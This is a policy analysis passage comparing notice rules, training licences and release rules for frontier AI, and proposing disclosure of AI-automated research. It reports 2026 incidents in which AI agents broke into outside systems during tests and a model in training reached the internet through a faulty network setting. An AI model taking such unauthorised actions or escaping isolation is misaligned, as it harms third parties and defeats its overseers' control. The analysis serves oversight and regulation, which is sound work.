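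A plain notice rule may require a developer to describe the sandbox it uses during training and testing, but it doesn't require the sandbox to work. A licence can set conditions on isolation, monitoring and record-keeping. Legislators could also impose the same security duties on every large run without requiring approval. A rule that applies only at release comes too late to cover training and testing. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally cautious about new regulation, but he considers training security the least controversial of the current proposals because much of it is basic security practice. He would also require developers to watch for unauthorised activity by their agents and report serious incidents involving internal models.

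### From internal use to published weights

A licence to train a model covers the developer's internal use of the finished model only if the licence's conditions continue after the training run, and a rule on release doesn't cover internal use at all. A rule on use can cover it if the developer's own staff count as users. Americans for Responsible Innovation would do this by defining "deployment" to include internal use.

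State laws require companies to summarize their assessments of internal use, but let them decide how much protection is enough. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists criticisms of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, including that the company's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

Neither a notice rule nor a training licence controls who uses a model after release. Officials who approved a security plan before training would not know whether customers could later get around the model's safeguards. A rule on release could require tests and safeguards beforehand, but some users would still get around the safeguards, so the state would also need laws against misuse.

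In August, the federal government finalised its voluntary framework for testing models before release, but it had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. The August blueprint claims that the administration was already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards or train the model further. The extra training usually takes far less compute than the original run, so neither a notice rule nor a licensing rule with a high compute threshold covers it. To prevent such changes, officials would have to forbid publishing the weights, either as a condition of a training licence or under a release rule.

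A ban on publishing model weights would be expensive for ordinary businesses. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that companies in many industries benefit from their lower cost (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Some companies build products on published weights. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, used a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI for its flagship model, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Officials would not have learned about Moonshot's training run from a US notice rule, and Anysphere might not have had to report its additional training either.

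### Foreign developers and government projects

The United States can't make a company in Beijing apply for an American licence before training a model, but it can regulate the use of that model at home. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, describes a milder idea, which is to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. These rules might reduce American dependence on Chinese models, but people elsewhere could still use them.

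Controls on computing take effect earlier. On 16 November the Department of Commerce restricted remote access to advanced American computing through data centres in third countries, according to *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Such controls may prevent or delay a foreign run, but officials don't learn from them what foreign developers are training on chips they already own.

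Government projects are even harder to regulate. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian power reactors but not the Navy's. A licensing agency would also struggle to refuse a licence to another part of its own government. A release rule would do little, because a military might never release its model. Legislators could instead require an independent review within government, perhaps by an inspector general or a committee with security clearance. A notice rule could still cover private contractors if it did not exempt defence work.

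| Gap | Would a licence to train close it? | Would a rule on release or use close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models below the threshold | No, if the threshold is the same | Yes, if it depends on abilities |
| Changes after filing | Partly: changes to the run, but not later scaffolding | Partly: it could require new tests |
| Conduct during training and testing | Yes, if its conditions cover both | No |
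| Internal use | Only if its conditions continue after training | Only if it covers the developer's own use |
| Release and misuse | No | Partly |
| Published weights that others modify | Only by preventing publication | Only by preventing publication |
| Developers abroad | No | Partly, for use at home |
| State and military projects | Unlikely | No |

The clearest advantage of a training licence over a notice rule is that it can regulate what the developer does during the run. To also cover later testing and internal use, officials would have to keep the licence's conditions in force for as long as the developer had the model, which would make it much like a licence for the company.

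### The incidents of 2026

The Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal gives a realistic idea of what officials might have learned if developers had filed a notice before training the models involved in this year's incidents. It would have covered planned runs, security, and tests of whether a model could assist in cyberattacks, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Officials could have learned from a notice that OpenAI's earlier models were good at hacking and that a more capable one was coming. The notice would probably not have described the test, which OpenAI may not have designed when training began. Licence conditions on isolation would have applied to the test if they covered testing as well as training.

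A condition on monitoring might have been just as useful. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the intrusion, about a week after Hugging Face detected it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Live monitoring of the agents might have let OpenAI stop them before Hugging Face noticed.

Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and discovered that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Outside evaluators had supplied the test environments, so a notice about training would probably not have mentioned the faulty settings. A licence would have helped only if it made the developer responsible for its contractors' environments. It could also have required staff to check the records promptly.

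Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*). A ban on breaking into computers might not have covered this, since anyone can fill in a public form, but a license condition that kept test agents off the live internet would have covered it.

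A notice filed before training would not have warned officials that an AI agent would access Australia's Medicare portal this year, because a training plan does not list the websites an agent may later reach. Licence conditions on isolation would have covered the agent if it was in training or under test, but if it was working for a customer, regulators would have needed a rule on release or use. Australian officials would also have needed whichever government received the notice to share the information.

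On 20 September an OpenAI model in training reached the internet through a faulty network setting. Under a notice rule, officials could have learned that the run was under way and that OpenAI meant to keep the model offline, which would have falsely reassured them. Licence conditions on isolation and monitoring would have applied directly. They might not have prevented the incident, since OpenAI had just strengthened the same defences. But OpenAI would have broken a legal condition, and officials could have decided when training resumed, a decision the company made itself.

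A duty to report incidents would have helped in most of these cases, even without a licence. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Jay Clayton, who heads President Trump's AI task force, says the group is considering mandatory incident reporting, and its recommendations are due by the beginning of February 2027. Clayton has already rejected the excuse that an agent acted on its own, saying "If your product does that, you are responsible."

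### AI that helps build its successors

Using AI to develop more capable AI is now the most discussed of these gaps. It is a form of internal use, but it can also make every other rule go out of date sooner. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) found in January that AI systems were already becoming integral to research at the leading companies. By July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan et al., 2026).

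METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's confidential research, interviewing staff and examining unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but considers this figure uncertain. On a simple reading, Anthropic's pace without that help would have risen to only about 1.2 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18). METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the key stages of training entirely on its own.

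METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If METR was right, officials reading notices about the size of each run would have seen nothing unusual.

Not everyone accepts METR's interpretation. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, reports in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that sceptics blame Anthropic's heavy redactions for a lack of rigour. Some also think Anthropic's progress follows from even faster growth in its spending on compute, he reports. Both views could be partly right, because companies also use compute for experiments and for running research agents, which a notice limited to training runs would not cover.

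In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The group's August blueprint had already described how such a requirement could work. It borrows from US securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly reports and announce important events in between. AI developers would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated their research.

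In each filing, developers would report figures an auditor could check, such as the share of compute spent on autonomous work and the share of AI outputs a person had examined. They could add their own estimates of the hours of human work the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also report whether supervisors had enough time and information to judge the AI's work, and whether people could intervene before the company used it.

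The share of outputs examined is useful because it can show a drop in oversight that a count of reviews would miss. Suppose research agents make 10,000 changes to a company's code each month and engineers check half of them. A year later the agents make 100,000 changes a month and engineers check 5 percent. The engineers still check 5,000 changes a month, but the number of unchecked changes has risen from 5,000 to 95,000.

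The filings would be confidential, and public summaries would cover only safety, evaluation and oversight. A developer could face penalties for knowingly false statements but never for a truthful disclosure alone, which removes one reason to hide bad news. The regulator could examine a company whose filing looked worrying. OpenAI has gone further in one respect, arguing that the public also needs to understand how the most capable systems drive research inside the companies (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*).

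Disclosure also depends on what the developer notices. *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale* (2026), another Romanian report, describes an amended stock-market filing of 2 November in which Anthropic admitted that it had failed to identify significant accelerations in its development before they happened, and might fail again. The blueprint's four-day deadline starts only when the company discovers the change, so regular measurements are a necessary backup. But if a company could build a new generation of models every 30 days, three generations would pass between quarterly filings.

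Some people want limits now, as well as information. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). Amodei proposed a more specific limit, a wait before a model helps build its successor. Ball would support laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but warns against treating all use of AI in AI research as dangerous, since researchers have long used AI in their work.

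Any limit must also define what it covers. Lorica asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training program, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. A disclosure rule can avoid some of this difficulty, because developers would report how much of each kind of work AI does and legislators wouldn't have to decide how much is unlawful. Those reports could later help legislators write a workable limit.

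### The defenders' reply

Defenders of notice can accept most of these gaps, because they never meant a register to replace rules on security, release or misuse. They want officials to use it to find out where such rules are necessary and whom to hold responsible. Ziosi and colleagues defend California's disclosure law similarly, writing that it should not be the end of US regulation of advanced AI and that later policy must address problems including recursive self-improvement.

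Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. This is a reason to begin with information, because auditors can't do much until someone has decided what they should check.

The reply is convincing where officials can use the information to enforce another law, such as export controls. It is weaker for the incidents of 2026, where officials might have had no law to apply even after receiving a perfect notice. The main US law against hacking generally applies only to someone who accesses a computer knowingly or intentionally, so a developer that didn't know what its agents were doing may not have broken it.

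The notice must also contain the right information. A rule about planned training runs does not require companies to report incidents. If the companies had promptly reported their incidents to one office, officials could have seen by early August that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reached real computers during tests, which would have been good evidence for a rule on isolating test environments.
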